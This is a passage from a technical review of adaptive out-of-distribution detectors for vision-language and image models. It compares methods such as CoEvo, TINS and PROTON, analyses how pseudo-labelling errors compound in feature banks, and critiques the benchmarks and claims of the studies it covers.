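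The proof is easy to repair if the algorithm is changed to rescale a prototype only when its length exceeds 1. The prototypes would then stay in the solid ball, and the same argument would give the same bound. But the guarantee for the published algorithm would remain unproven. The experimental results don't depend on this guarantee.

### Tests on ImageNet

With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and four OOD datasets, Hu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 97.75% and an FPR95 of 12.79% over ten runs. AdaNeg, an earlier method that also learns from the stream, scores 96.66% and 18.92%. The gain varies by dataset. FPR95 falls from 31.3% to 17.1% on Textures, a set of surface patterns, and from 34.3% to 28.6% on the scene photographs of Places. On iNaturalist, it was already below 1%.

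The detector also did well when the ID images looked unusual. When the ID data was ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, its FPR95 was 21.0%, compared with 35.3% for AdaNeg and 43.2% for NegLabel. On ImageNet sketches, its lead over AdaNeg was only two percentage points. These tests set the threshold on the shifted images, so they don't measure how many false alarms a threshold chosen beforehand would cause.

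Arrival order had little effect, as expected if it cannot affect admission. FPR95 was 12.8% for a shuffled stream, 13.3% when all the ID images came first and 13.8% when all the OOD images came first. When the four OOD datasets arrived one after another without a reset, FPR95 stayed between 12.6% and 13.5%. None of the tests varied the contamination rate, which is the share of OOD inputs in the stream.

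A simpler version drops the negative words, selects images by their MCM score and updates only the prototypes of the known (ID) classes. It lowered FPR95 from MCM's 43.9% to 30.5%, so updating the ID prototypes helps by itself, although AUROC on Places fell from 90.3% to 88.6%.

### Keeping known classes out of the negative set

A negative set that grows from the stream can take in ID images, which makes images of the known classes more likely to be mistaken for OOD. AdaNeg (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) stores features of test images as visual OOD prototypes but leaves the negative words unchanged. It chooses which images to store by comparing a score with a fixed threshold. As Hu and colleagues note, its final score adds the original NegLabel score, which reduces the effect of any error in the stored features.

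*Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoEvo, a detector that also updates its set of negative words. CoEvo stores visual features for both known classes and negative words. It first scores an image with 80% of the weight on text and 20% on visual features. It then chooses a threshold that splits recent scores into two compact groups, much like the pruning rule in open-world test-time training, and makes no updates for images near that threshold. If CoEvo classifies an image as OOD, it stores the image's features and adds the five words closest to the image to the negative set. If it classifies the image as ID, it stores the features under a known class and adds the five words most distant from the image to the negative set. It then scores the image again with 20% of the weight on text and 80% on visual features.

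CoEvo's earlier labels affect its later ones, because the first score already uses the words and features that earlier images added. If CoEvo mistook a dusty car for an OOD input, it would add the words closest to that image to its negative set. The published rule excludes words already in the set, but not synonyms of the known classes, so "automobile" might qualify. Adding it would lower the score of every later car. Tang and colleagues limit such damage by keeping the text prototypes of the known classes fixed. On the four OOD datasets, FPR95 was 25.0% with no updates, 21.8% with new words only, 17.4% with new visual features only and 10.2% with both.

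Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, a team that includes three of OODD's authors, address the problem directly. For each suspected OOD image, TINS learns an artificial word. It keeps CLIP frozen and adjusts a placeholder in the phrase "a photo of …" over 30 steps, minimising

1 − cos(t, z) + 0.3 × [the average over known classes c of 1 + cos(t, μ(c))],

where t is the text vector of the phrase, z is the image vector and μ(c) is a class prototype averaged from 16 labelled training images. The first part draws the new word towards the image and the second keeps it away from the known classes. TINS then discards the word if it is at least as close to any class prototype as that class's own name is. Because the prototypes come from labelled images and never move, a wrong admission cannot weaken this check.

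The words already in TINS's negative set affect which images can add more. TINS treats an image as suspect if its score under the current set is below 0.3, and the size of the set can affect that score. Suppose an ID image's known classes contribute 1.5 to the NegLabel formula and each negative word contributes 0.001. With 2,000 words, the score is 1.5/3.5, or 0.43. With 4,000, it is 1.5/5.5, or 0.27, so the image becomes suspect and can add a word to the set, although only the size of the set has changed.

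Yang and colleagues remove this effect by splitting the negative words into equal groups, scoring the image against the average word in each group, and then averaging the group scores. They also shuffle the words between groups so that an OOD image doesn't keep a high score just because all the relevant words are in one group. For example, if the known classes contribute 1 and two groups of negative words contribute 0 and 4, the group scores are 1 and 0.2, which average 0.6. If the same words are spread evenly, each group contributes 2 and the average is 0.33.

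Their ablation shows how much each part contributes on the four OOD datasets:

| Version of TINS | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Adding learned words with none of the safeguards | 44.3% |
| With grouping | 24.0% |
| With grouping and separation from known classes | 18.3% |
| With grouping and shuffling | 9.9% |
| With grouping, shuffling and separation | 6.7% |

Learning words without safeguards performed much worse than NegLabel's fixed list, which has an FPR95 of 25.4% on this benchmark. Most of the improvement came from grouping and shuffling, which change how the detector scores an image. Keeping the learned words away from the known classes reduced FPR95 by a further three to six points. In these tests, contamination by ID images harmed detection, but less than poor scoring of a growing word set did.

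TINS also has a buffer that returns some displaced words to the set. The buffer made almost no difference on the standard test, but it reduced average FPR95 from 14.1% to 9.6% when the OOD datasets arrived in sequence.

### A confidence gate on medical images

*PROTON* (Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues, 2026) stores only prototypes of the known classes, so it has no negative set to contaminate. Each prototype is the average of up to 100 recent image features. PROTON adds an image to the prototype of its top class if the frozen model gives that class a probability of at least 0.7, so the labelling is frozen-reference. The final score combines MCM with the distance to the nearest prototype, and the distance gets more weight when MCM scores in the stream vary widely. PROTON scores each image before storing it, so no image can influence its own score.

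The main test used photographs of the retina, with healthy eyes and diabetic retinopathy as the known classes. PROTON raised AUROC from 53.9% to 62.7% on other eye diseases and from 76.4% to 84.5% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On retinal images from an ultra-wide-field camera, AUROC rose from 42.4% to 66.3%. Das and colleagues count this change of camera as OOD even when the disease is a known class. A driving system in fog needs the opposite convention, in which known objects still count as in-distribution when the imaging conditions change.

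That choice makes gating difficult because the frozen model gives wide-field images nearly the same confidence as ordinary ones, so a confidence threshold can't keep them out of the prototypes. The results with different streams fit this explanation. AUROC on wide-field images was 67.4% when ID images made up 90% of the stream and 50.9% when they made up 10%. The lower figure was still above the frozen model's score, but most of the gain was lost.

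The gate's contribution is unclear. In the component test, adding it raised AUROC on wide-field images from 62.7% to 66.3%. In a separate test, a threshold of 0.5 gave 66.2%. With only two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so that threshold admits every image and should match the version without a gate. The gate's benefit is therefore 3.6 points going by the first test, but only 0.1 going by the second.

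### Design and performance compared

| Method | What the stream updates | What decides admission | Protection against wrong admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaNeg | Visual OOD prototypes | A score and a fixed threshold | The final score includes the frozen NegLabel score |
| Hu and colleagues | Visual prototypes of known classes and of negative words | The frozen NegLabel score | A wide band of images that update nothing |
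| CoEvo | Negative words, and visual features on both sides | A score from the current words and features | An uncertain band, and fixed text prototypes for known classes |
| TINS | Learned negative words | A score from the current negative set | Separation from fixed prototypes of labelled images |
| PROTON | Visual prototypes of known classes | Confidence of the frozen model | A minimum confidence |

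Four of these methods have ImageNet-1K results with the same version of CLIP. "Similar classes" means the two OpenOOD datasets whose images most resemble ImageNet's classes.

| Method | AUROC, four datasets | FPR95, four datasets | AUROC, similar classes | FPR95, similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel, no updates | 94.2% | 25.4% | 75.2% | 69.5% |
| AdaNeg | 96.7% | 18.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
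| CoEvo | 98.0% | 10.2% | 75.4% | 64.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | 97.8% | 12.8% | 85.8% | 52.9% |
| TINS | 98.5% | 6.7% | 82.7% | 57.9% |

TINS performs best on the four standard datasets, with the help of 16,000 labelled images that the other methods don't use. On similar classes, the method with frozen admission performs best, while CoEvo's AUROC on those classes is about the same as it is without updates. The methods differ in too many other ways for the table to show that frozen admission is the reason for the better result on similar classes.

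These benchmarks contain far more OOD images than most deployed systems would receive. Tang and colleagues tested other mixtures, using scene photographs from SUN as the OOD data. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, FPR95 was 21.6% for NegLabel, which is frozen, 8.0% for AdaNeg and 5.3% for CoEvo. With 100 ID images for every OOD image, it was 19.7%, 17.4% and 14.8%. CoEvo's advantage over NegLabel therefore shrank from 16 percentage points to 5, and AdaNeg's from 14 to 2. With 100 OOD images for every ID image, AdaNeg's FPR95 was 28%, worse than NegLabel's 23%.

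Tang and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted as ID, but the values in this test fit the reverse definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, the share of ID images flagged as OOD. The results with only 100 ID images are all whole percentages, while none of the results with only 100 OOD images are. If so, AdaNeg's five-point deficit with 100 ID images is a difference of only five images. The shrinking advantage with 100 OOD images is also uncertain because so few images set the threshold, though both adaptive methods show it.

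## How labelling errors compound

In closed-loop labelling, when the detector wrongly stores a car as OOD, it becomes more likely to store the next similar car as OOD too. The total number of errors depends on how many further errors each one causes. If every ten wrong entries lead to one more, the total ends up about 11% above the original number. If every ten lead to nine more, the total ends up at ten times the original number. If every ten lead to ten or more, errors keep accumulating until they fill the store.

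Balachandran wrote an equation for how labelling errors compound in a memory bank of OOD features and estimated its coefficients from 4.3 million admissions. The equation also includes a term for errors the detector would make even if the bank contained no mislabelled features. These make up nearly all of the errors when the stream contains very few OOD inputs.

### The impurity recursion

Suppose a bank of OOD features holds n entries, of which m are really ID. Its impurity is r = m/n. The next batch adds k entries, of which w are wrong, so the new impurity is (m + w)/(n + k). Subtracting the old impurity gives

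change in r = [k/(n + k)] × (w/k − r).

New entries move the bank's impurity toward their own error rate. For example, a bank with 27 wrong entries out of 90 has an impurity of 0.30. If five of the next ten entries are wrong, the impurity rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.02, to 0.32.

Up to this point the equation is only bookkeeping. Balachandran then assumes that the expected share of wrong admissions depends only on the current impurity, and fits it with a straight line:

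q(r) = a + br.

Here a is the share of admissions that would be wrong if the bank were clean. The slope b measures feedback as the increase in the share of wrong admissions when the bank goes from entirely clean to entirely wrong. Feedback arises because the detector scores inputs partly by their similarity to the bank, so stored cars raise the OOD scores of other cars.

On average, the bank stops changing when new entries are exactly as impure as old ones, which means q(r) = r. Solving r = a + br gives the equilibrium

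r* = a/(1 − b).

Adding up the errors in rounds gives the same result. A clean bank produces a share a of errors, these cause a further ab, those cause ab², and so on. The sum a + ab + ab² + … equals a/(1 − b), so feedback amplifies the original errors by a factor of 1/(1 − b).

The formula holds when b is below 1 and a/(1 − b) is at most 1. The bank fills completely with errors if a/(1 − b) is greater than 1, or if b is 1 or more and a is above zero.

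### Forced and reinforced errors

At equilibrium, the wrong entries consist of forced errors, which the admission rule would make even with a clean bank, and reinforced errors, which earlier errors cause. Forced errors make up a fraction a of all entries, and reinforced errors make up a fraction br*. In Balachandran's fits for four contamination rates, the proportions of the two kinds differ greatly.

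| OOD share of stream | a (forced) | b | Equilibrium impurity | br* (reinforced) | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 10 |

Feedback multiplies errors most when the smallest share of the bank is wrong. When half the stream is OOD, feedback turns each forced error into ten, but forced errors are so rare that four-fifths of the bank is still correct. Feedback adds almost nothing when 1% of the stream is OOD, because nearly all of the bank is wrong even without it.

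The admission rule explains the result at 1% contamination, because the detector in these experiments stores a fixed share of every batch regardless of its contents. Suppose it receives batches of 100 inputs and stores the ten it ranks as most likely to be OOD. At 1% contamination, the average batch contains one OOD input. Even with a perfect ranking, the detector would store that input and nine ID inputs, so 90% of the inputs it stored would be ID.

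Bursty streams, in which OOD inputs arrive in contiguous blocks, make this worse. If a block of 50 OOD inputs arrives once every 50 batches, the detector can store only ten of them from that batch. It has to fill the other 490 places with ID inputs, so 98% of its admissions are wrong. In a shuffled stream that is half OOD, a perfect ranking would make no errors, so any errors come from imperfect ranking, which wrong entries in the bank can make worse.

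The fitted split at 1% would not be very reliable on its own, because in bursty streams at that rate the banks became at least 90% impure within a few batches, which left few admissions at low impurity for estimating a. But the arithmetic of the fixed share supports the same conclusion without any fitting.

Forced and reinforced errors need different remedies. Frozen-reference labelling removes the feedback that causes reinforced errors, so b becomes 0 and impurity falls to a. With the coefficients in the table, impurity would fall from 0.74 to 0.17 at 10% contamination, but only from 0.97 to 0.94 at 1%. To keep its bank clean at 1%, the detector must be able to skip storage when a batch contains no OOD inputs.

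### How quickly early mistakes fade

When b is below 1, the straight-line model has a single equilibrium, which the bank approaches from any starting point. A bank that starts with many errors therefore ends up with the same average impurity as one that starts clean, but the time this takes depends heavily on b.

Suppose the bank holds at most N entries and removes old ones at random to make room for k new ones per batch. Each batch then multiplies the expected distance from equilibrium by 1 − (k/N)(1 − b). With 1,000 entries and ten new ones per batch, an early excess of errors halves in about 70 batches if b is 0.03, and in about 690 if b is 0.90. Balachandran's implementation removes the oldest entries first, which adds a delay but does not change the equilibrium.

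Early errors fade more slowly in a bank with no size limit, like AdaODD's, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of it. The expected distance from equilibrium falls roughly in proportion to n^−(1−b), where n is the size of the bank. To halve an early excess, the bank has to double in size if b is 0.03, grow 20-fold if b is 0.77, and grow about 1,000-fold if b is 0.90. Few systems would run long enough to grow 1,000-fold, so an early error can be permanent in practice when b is that high.

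### Two prototypes that start swapped

Other update rules have no single equilibrium, so early errors can permanently determine the outcome. The simplest case has one ID prototype and one OOD prototype. Suppose each feature vector is a single number, with all ID inputs at 2 and all OOD inputs at 8. The ID prototype starts at 6 and the OOD prototype at 4, so each is closer to the other class's inputs than to its own.

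The detector labels each input by its closer prototype, so it labels an OOD input at 8 as ID and an ID input at 2 as OOD. If each update keeps 90% of the old prototype and takes 10% from the new inputs, the ID prototype moves from 6 to 6.2 and the OOD prototype from 4 to 3.8. After ten such updates, they are at about 7.3 and 2.7. Every label has been wrong, and the growing gap between the prototypes makes the next labels look more certain.

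More unlabelled data cannot correct swapped ID and OOD prototypes, because the update rule treats the two symmetrically. Swapping their names would change nothing in later updates except the names. The unlabelled inputs show that there are two groups, but identifying the ID group requires information from outside the update loop.

DART, the detector by Lee and colleagues, uses the classifier's confidence to split the first batch. It labels the more confident part ID and the rest OOD, then averages each part to get its two prototypes. If corruption makes the classifier less confident about known objects than about foreign ones, the prototypes start swapped. Lee and colleagues note that later updates then keep them swapped, so DART periodically checks for this.

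Research on self-training gives a more general version of the example. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) treats one round of pseudo-labelling as a function that turns the classifier's old alignment with the truth into a new one. Suppose the two groups form equally large, round Gaussian clouds with spread σ, centred on μ and −μ, where μ has length 1. A classifier with direction β, also of length 1, assigns an input to the first group if β·x is positive. Its alignment is c = β·μ, which is 1 if the direction is exactly right and −1 if it is exactly reversed. With unlimited data, averaging the inputs after multiplying each by its pseudo-label (+1 or −1) gives the new direction

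[2Φ(c/σ) − 1] μ + 2σφ(c/σ) β,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. The first bracket has the same sign as c. A classifier that starts even slightly aligned therefore moves towards μ, and one that starts slightly reversed moves towards −μ.

With σ = 1, an initial alignment of 0.3 rises to 0.54 after one round and 0.80 after two. The share of correct labels rises from 62% to 70% and then 79%, compared with 84% for the best possible direction. An initial alignment of −0.3 falls to −0.54 and then −0.80, and the share of correct labels drops from 38% to 30% and then 21%.

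Proofs that self-training succeeds therefore assume a good enough start. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves convergence to the best classifier for a broader family of distributions, and shows that a fixed number of labelled examples is enough to produce the initial labels. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) finds that the classifier's direction becomes optimal in the long run if it starts out positively aligned with the optimal direction. Even with the right direction, the decision boundary may be in the wrong place if the groups differ in size, as they usually do in OOD detection because OOD inputs are rare.

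### Banks with two stable states

Balachandran's theory also allows a bank to have two stable states. This requires q(r) to be S-shaped: flat for a nearly clean bank, steep in the middle and flat again for a nearly full one. Such a curve can cross the line q = r three times. An invented example is

q(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.5)(r − 0.9),

which crosses at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. At an impurity of 0.4, 38% of new entries are wrong, slightly less than in the bank, so impurity drifts down to 0.1. At 0.6, 62% are wrong, so it drifts up to 0.9. The crossing at 0.5 is unstable, and a few unlucky admissions near it can decide where the bank ends up.

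The bank can also jump from one state to the other and stay there after the cause is gone, which is called hysteresis. Suppose a change in the stream adds four percentage points to q at every level of impurity. The two lower crossings disappear, and a bank that was steady at an impurity of 0.1 climbs to about 0.97. When the stream returns to normal, impurity falls only to 0.9, because that state is still stable. The bank would return to the low state by itself only if q fell about four points below its original level.

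A single cleaning has a lasting effect only if the bank has more than one stable state. In the example, removing enough wrong entries to bring impurity below 0.5 would solve the problem for as long as the stream stayed the same. A bank with only one stable state would drift back to its old impurity after any cleaning.

Balachandran did not observe two stable states. The fitted curves were close to straight lines. Testing for hysteresis would require varying the contamination rate within a run, which none of the experiments did.

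In other adaptive systems, some runs do collapse while others don't. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports repeated runs of EATA, which updates a classifier's weights during use, on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs whose mix of classes changed over time. None of the three runs with stable settings collapsed, but four of the eight with aggressive settings did. In the wider experiments, error tended to rise as the pseudo-labels became concentrated in fewer classes. Two stable states would produce such a split between runs, but eight runs can't rule out a single unstable process that sometimes collapses before the stream ends.

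### Experiments in 96 settings

To test the theory, Balachandran used stored features from image classifiers, general-purpose image models such as CLIP, text models and document models. Combining these features with various ID and OOD datasets gave 96 settings. Each stream was 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% OOD and arrived either shuffled or in bursts. Balachandran compared each adaptive detector with a frozen version of itself.

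In bursty streams with at most 10% contamination, the AUROC of the detector with a bank of OOD features fell by an average of 16.3 points, and more than 90% of its bank consisted of ID inputs. (The paper's abstract gives 16.3 points as the maximum loss, but the main text shows that it is the mean.) At 1% contamination, bursty streams harmed the detector in all 96 settings, by up to 41 points. A rerun with five new random seeds gave an average loss of 11.4 points and harm in 84% of runs. The rerun used the same 96 settings, so it reduces the chance that the result came from unusual random streams but would not reveal problems in the experiment's design.

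The detector's threshold stayed fixed while its scores changed, and the detector ended up flagging almost nothing. Its false-alarm rate therefore fell towards zero, so an operator who monitored only false alarms might mistake the failure for an improvement.

A second detector kept a bank of ID features, where it stored the inputs that looked most familiar. It lost only 2.6 points on average, and 2.8 in the rerun. A wrong entry in that bank is an OOD input, so a stream with few OOD inputs can add only a few wrong entries. The danger would be greater in heavily contaminated streams, since the fitted slope for the ID bank rises from 0.04 at 5% contamination to 0.96 at 50%.

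In 12 of the settings, Balachandran also varied the share of each batch that the detectors stored. When the share rose from 5% to 50%, the average loss for the OOD bank rose from 8 to 37 points. Forced errors would produce this pattern, because storing more of each batch in the OOD bank means storing more ID inputs there. The ID bank's average loss never exceeded two points.

Part of the 16.3-point loss may come from the scoring formula rather than from wrong entries. Balachandran reports that scoring inputs against an OOD bank reduced AUROC on these features even when the bank was clean. The paper does not separate the two effects.

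### Whether the slope measures feedback

Balachandran emphasises that the slope b is just below 1 in every setting, between 0.929 and 0.959, and calls this class of detector "near-critical by design". However, each fit combines streams from all four contamination rates, which can produce a slope near 1 even without feedback.

Plotting the error rate of new entries against the bank's impurity can give a slope of 1 even when the bank has no influence on admissions (b = 0). If 90% of new entries are always wrong in one stream and 10% in another, the banks' impurities settle at 0.9 and 0.1, and the line through (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) has a slope of 1. Any banks that have settled at different impurities will lie along this line, because at equilibrium new entries are wrong as often as existing ones.

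Fitting each contamination rate separately confirms that the combined slope is misleading. For the OOD bank, the combined slope is 0.947, but the slope is only 0.03 at 1% contamination and 0.42 at 5%. Balachandran acknowledges that the combined value reflects how these detectors admit inputs rather than a property of the features.

The slopes for each contamination rate may have the same problem, since each fit still combines many settings. The frozen detector's AUROC ranges from 62% to 99.5% across the settings, so some are much harder than others. A hard setting will tend to have both an impure bank and many wrong admissions, which steepens the fitted line. The paper reports fits for each setting and for each contamination rate, but none that hold both constant. The slope of 0.90 at 50% contamination therefore probably overestimates the feedback.

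*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) tests the effect of feedback directly by removing it from language models that keep learning while they generate text. With feedback, a model writes a passage, updates its weights on that passage and then writes the next one. Keeping these updates, rather than discarding them, increased the prediction loss on human-written text by 3.01 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) in a small model and 6.00 nats in a medium-sized one.

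Luo and colleagues then let a frozen copy of the model write all the passages while a separate copy learned from them. This removed more than 98% of the damage in both models. In the small model, the learning copy's weights moved further from their starting values than they had in the closed loop. The damage therefore came from the changed model writing its own later training text, not from the amount of learning.

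The harm appeared only after many updates. Over a short stream, the closed loop performed about as well as the control. Luo and colleagues also replaced 33 of the 105 generated passages with human-written ones. Spacing these evenly left 6% of the original harm, but grouping them left about 60%, because the model could then learn from its own output for longer stretches. Bursts can therefore do harm through feedback as well as through forced admissions.

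Language models differ too much from memory banks for these numbers to carry over, but the experimental design would. A detector could store the same share of every batch while ranking the inputs with its original, frozen bank. Any difference in impurity between it and the ordinary detector would then be due to feedback. Balachandran's remedy, a gate that compares inputs with frozen data, also allows a batch to add nothing, so its success can't be used to work out how much of the harm came from feedback.

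### The claimed threshold and the tested detectors

Several of Balachandran's claims are stronger than the data. The paper calls the outcome "complete poisoning", meaning an impurity of 1, and states that a is at least 1 − b in every measured setting. But the combined coefficients are a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, which give an equilibrium impurity of 0.91. Of the four feature families, only the document models meet the condition for an impurity of 1. The other three have equilibria of about 0.85 to 0.87. The difference between 0.91 and 1 hardly affects how useful the bank is, but it matters for a theory about a sharp threshold. None of the measured slopes for the OOD bank reaches 1, so the experiments don't cover the case in which even a tiny a would fill the bank with errors.

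The straight-line fit also varies more between settings than the main text suggests. According to the appendix, the lowest R² for a single setting is 0.916, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and the main text's figure of at least 0.996 for all 96 settings applies to the combined fits.

The paper's "critical rate" is the lowest contamination rate at which the equilibrium impurity reaches one half. Balachandran reports that the predicted and observed values agree within a factor of about 3.2 in all 96 settings. The observed value is about 1%, the lowest rate tested. This agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because impurity rises as OOD inputs become rarer. With no OOD inputs, every entry in the OOD bank is wrong, so a search that included lower rates would put the critical rate at zero. An operator would need to know the rate above which impurity falls below one half, which the coefficients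 place somewhere between 10% and 50%. Balachandran ran no tests in that range.

The detectors in the experiments also differ from the published methods they represent. Balachandran's version of AdaODD stores only the most familiar-looking inputs, a fixed share of each batch, whereas the original by Zhang and colleagues applies a threshold with a margin and also stores inputs it judges OOD. The mild harm to the ID bank therefore doesn't show what happens when AdaODD stores ID inputs as OOD with a larger weight.

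OODD, by Yang and colleagues, stores its entries in a priority queue. Balachandran's version instead removes the oldest entries first, so it loses correct entries during the long gaps between bursts. It also selects new entries with a score that depends on the bank, which creates a feedback loop that OODD, with its fixed ID dictionary, does not have. OODD can still suffer from forced errors, because it fills its queue by rank.

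Balachandran is an independent researcher and the paper's only author. As of October 2026, no peer-reviewed version appears to exist, and the code is due for release only after acceptance, so other researchers can't yet rerun the experiments. The recursion is algebra and does not depend on these results. The argument about forced errors assumes only a fixed share of admissions and a low contamination rate. The size of the feedback and the average loss of 16.3 points come only from this unreplicated study.

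### Pseudo-labels that did not steadily worsen

*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that errors need not grow. It studies anomaly detection in tables, such as medical measurements. Huang, Qiao and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct normal rows and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. To simulate a shift, they divided each dataset's normal rows into clusters, trained only on rows from the largest, and tested on all the clusters together with the anomalies.

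Huang and colleagues' method, RTTAD, labels test rows as normal or anomalous where its predictions are most confident. It trains the network to reconstruct the normal rows well and the anomalous rows badly, then labels the rows again with the updated network, so each round's labels affect the next round's. Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels against the true labels over four rounds on four datasets.

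| Dataset | Anomalies in dataset | Normal labels correct, rounds 1–4 | Anomaly labels correct, rounds 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| breastw | 35% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
| cardiotocography | 22% | 98%, 75%, 96%, 74% | 59%, 52%, 24%, 67% |
| cardio | 9.6% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 91% | 88%, 82%, 76%, 88% |
| pendigits | 2.3% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 7%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the errors fluctuate and do not keep growing. The cardiotocography results fit this conclusion, since the share of correct anomaly labels fell to 24% and then recovered to 67%. On the cardio dataset, the anomaly labels got worse for three rounds before recovering. With only four rounds and one run per dataset, a slow decline would be hard to distinguish from noise. Every round also labelled the same test rows, so the experiment did not test a stream of new data.

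On pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digit measurements, 93% of the anomaly labels were wrong in the first round and all were wrong from the second round on. Pendigits has the smallest share of anomalies of the four datasets. As with the OOD bank at 1% contamination, nearly all the errors were present from the start, which left little room for growth. The cause may be different, however, because RTTAD does not store a fixed share of rows.

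Despite these labelling errors, adaptation raised the AUROC on pendigits from 41% to 73%. The normal labels were all correct, and the benefit of learning from them may have outweighed the harm from the incorrect ones. A system can therefore keep making the same errors and still benefit from adapting.

RTTAD also has safeguards that may have kept its errors from growing. Its AUROC averaged 84.1% across all 15 datasets, compared with 78.3% without adaptation. When Huang and colleagues removed the loss term that draws pseudo-normal rows towards known normal ones and pushes pseudo-anomalous rows away, AUROC fell to 64.3%. When they let the network adapt to the test rows without retaining the normal patterns it had learned, AUROC fell to 65.9%. Both versions did worse than no adaptation. Huang and colleagues did not track the pseudo-labels in these versions, so the drops could come from growing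 label errors or from the network forgetting what it had learned in training.

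## Filtering the samples that may update a prototype

An input with a wrong pseudo-label can distort a prototype only if the detector uses it in an update. Many detectors therefore use a filter that admits only inputs whose pseudo-labels look reliable. In the impurity recursion, a good filter lowers a, the share of admitted inputs that are wrongly labeled when the bank is clean, and may also weaken the feedback b. But a filter often relies on the same features and scores that produced the pseudo-label, so it can miss errors in that label.

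### Mistakes made with high confidence

The simplest filter is a confidence cut-off, which admits an input only if the network gives its top class a high enough probability. It is meant to exclude inputs near the boundary between classes, where wrong labels are most common. It keeps OOD inputs out only if they get lower confidence than ID inputs.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs are OOD. In clear weather, a cut-off admits 60% of the ID inputs and 10% of the OOD inputs, so 10 of the 550 admitted inputs are OOD, or 1.8%. In fog, the same cut-off admits 20% of each group, so 20 of the 200 admitted inputs are OOD. This is 10%, the same share as with no filter, and the filter has also discarded 80% of the data.

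*Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* raises the concern that low-entropy inputs, for which the network concentrates its probability on few classes, may be unreliable to collect when conditions change. Xing, Niu and colleagues describe a related problem in vision-language models, where the model keeps assigning some images of unknown classes to a particular known class with high confidence. A stricter cut-off would not remove these images, because it would reject less confident in-distribution images first.

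The evidence on filtering from the detectors described earlier is mixed. AdaODD missed more OOD images when its uncertain band was wider, and it was unclear whether PROTON's confidence gate helped.

### Combining similarity with uncertainty

Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, filter inputs with two signals instead of one. Their method, UAPA, adapts a classifier's normalisation layers during use. The first signal is the same kind of score that open-world test-time training starts with, 1 minus the input's highest cosine similarity to a class prototype. UAPA computes it with a copy of the original network whose learned weights stay fixed, and it uses the classifier's weight vectors as prototypes. The second signal comes from the raw outputs h(c) of the network that is adapting:

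U(x) = C / [sum over all C classes of (softplus(h(c)) + 1)].

The softplus function, ln(1 + eʰ), is close to h for large h and close to 0 for very negative h. With two classes, outputs of 8 and 0 give an uncertainty U of 0.19, and outputs of 1 and 0 give 0.50. Outputs of 8 and 8 give 0.11, although the network gives both classes the same probability, because U depends on the total size of the outputs, not on the difference between them. Hu, Bian and colleagues caution that U is not a calibrated estimate of uncertainty, since adding a constant to every output changes U but not the class probabilities.

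UAPA rescales U within each batch so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then takes a weighted average of the two signals and treats the input as ID if the result is below a fixed threshold. It trains the network to be more confident about the ID group and less confident about the OOD group. Only the ID group updates the class prototypes.

The ablations mixed corrupted CIFAR images with an equal number of corrupted SVHN images. One variant replaced the combined score with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits two bell curves to the scores and assigns each input to the more probable curve.

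| Version of UAPA | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-100-C | ID accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | ID accuracy, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.2% | 93.3% | 84.5% | 60.1% |
| Without similarity | 85.4% | 90.1% | 78.5% | 53.6% |
| Without uncertainty | 89.9% | 94.3% | 84.9% | 57.0% |
| Mixture model as the filter | 95.7% | 92.3% | 84.5% | 59.2% |
| Without prototype updates | 93.6% | 86.8% | 84.4% | 59.6% |

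Similarity to fixed prototypes helped on both datasets. Including uncertainty raised AUROC by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-100-C it lowered AUROC by 1.1 points, but more ID images were classified correctly. The mixture model did almost as well as the combined score. Hu, Bian and colleagues used one random seed throughout, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence for either filter. The filter also determines how each image trains the network, and the ablations don't separate that effect from the filter's effect on the prototypes.

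SVHN's house numbers look very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR. In a harder test, Hu, Bian and colleagues split the CIFAR classes, using 80% as known and 20% as OOD. UAPA's AUROC was 64.3%, compared with 62.9% for the best competing method. This means that in more than a third of pairs of one ID and one OOD image, UAPA scored the OOD image as more familiar.

### Averaging over class-wise buffers

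UAPA stores the features of images judged ID in a separate buffer for each predicted class. After ten batches that each contained at least one such image, it averages each non-empty buffer, moves that class's prototype a tenth of the way towards the average and empties the buffers.

A buffer reduces the effect of isolated errors. One odd image among 50 moves the average by a fiftieth of its distance from the average of the others. But if a fifth of the images labelled "bicycle" are foggy deer, deer will make up about a fifth of the buffer however many images it collects.

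Hu, Bian and colleagues did not test the buffers separately. Their ablation removes both the buffers and the prototype updates, so it can't show whether updating the prototypes after every batch would have worked equally well.

### Checking an input twice

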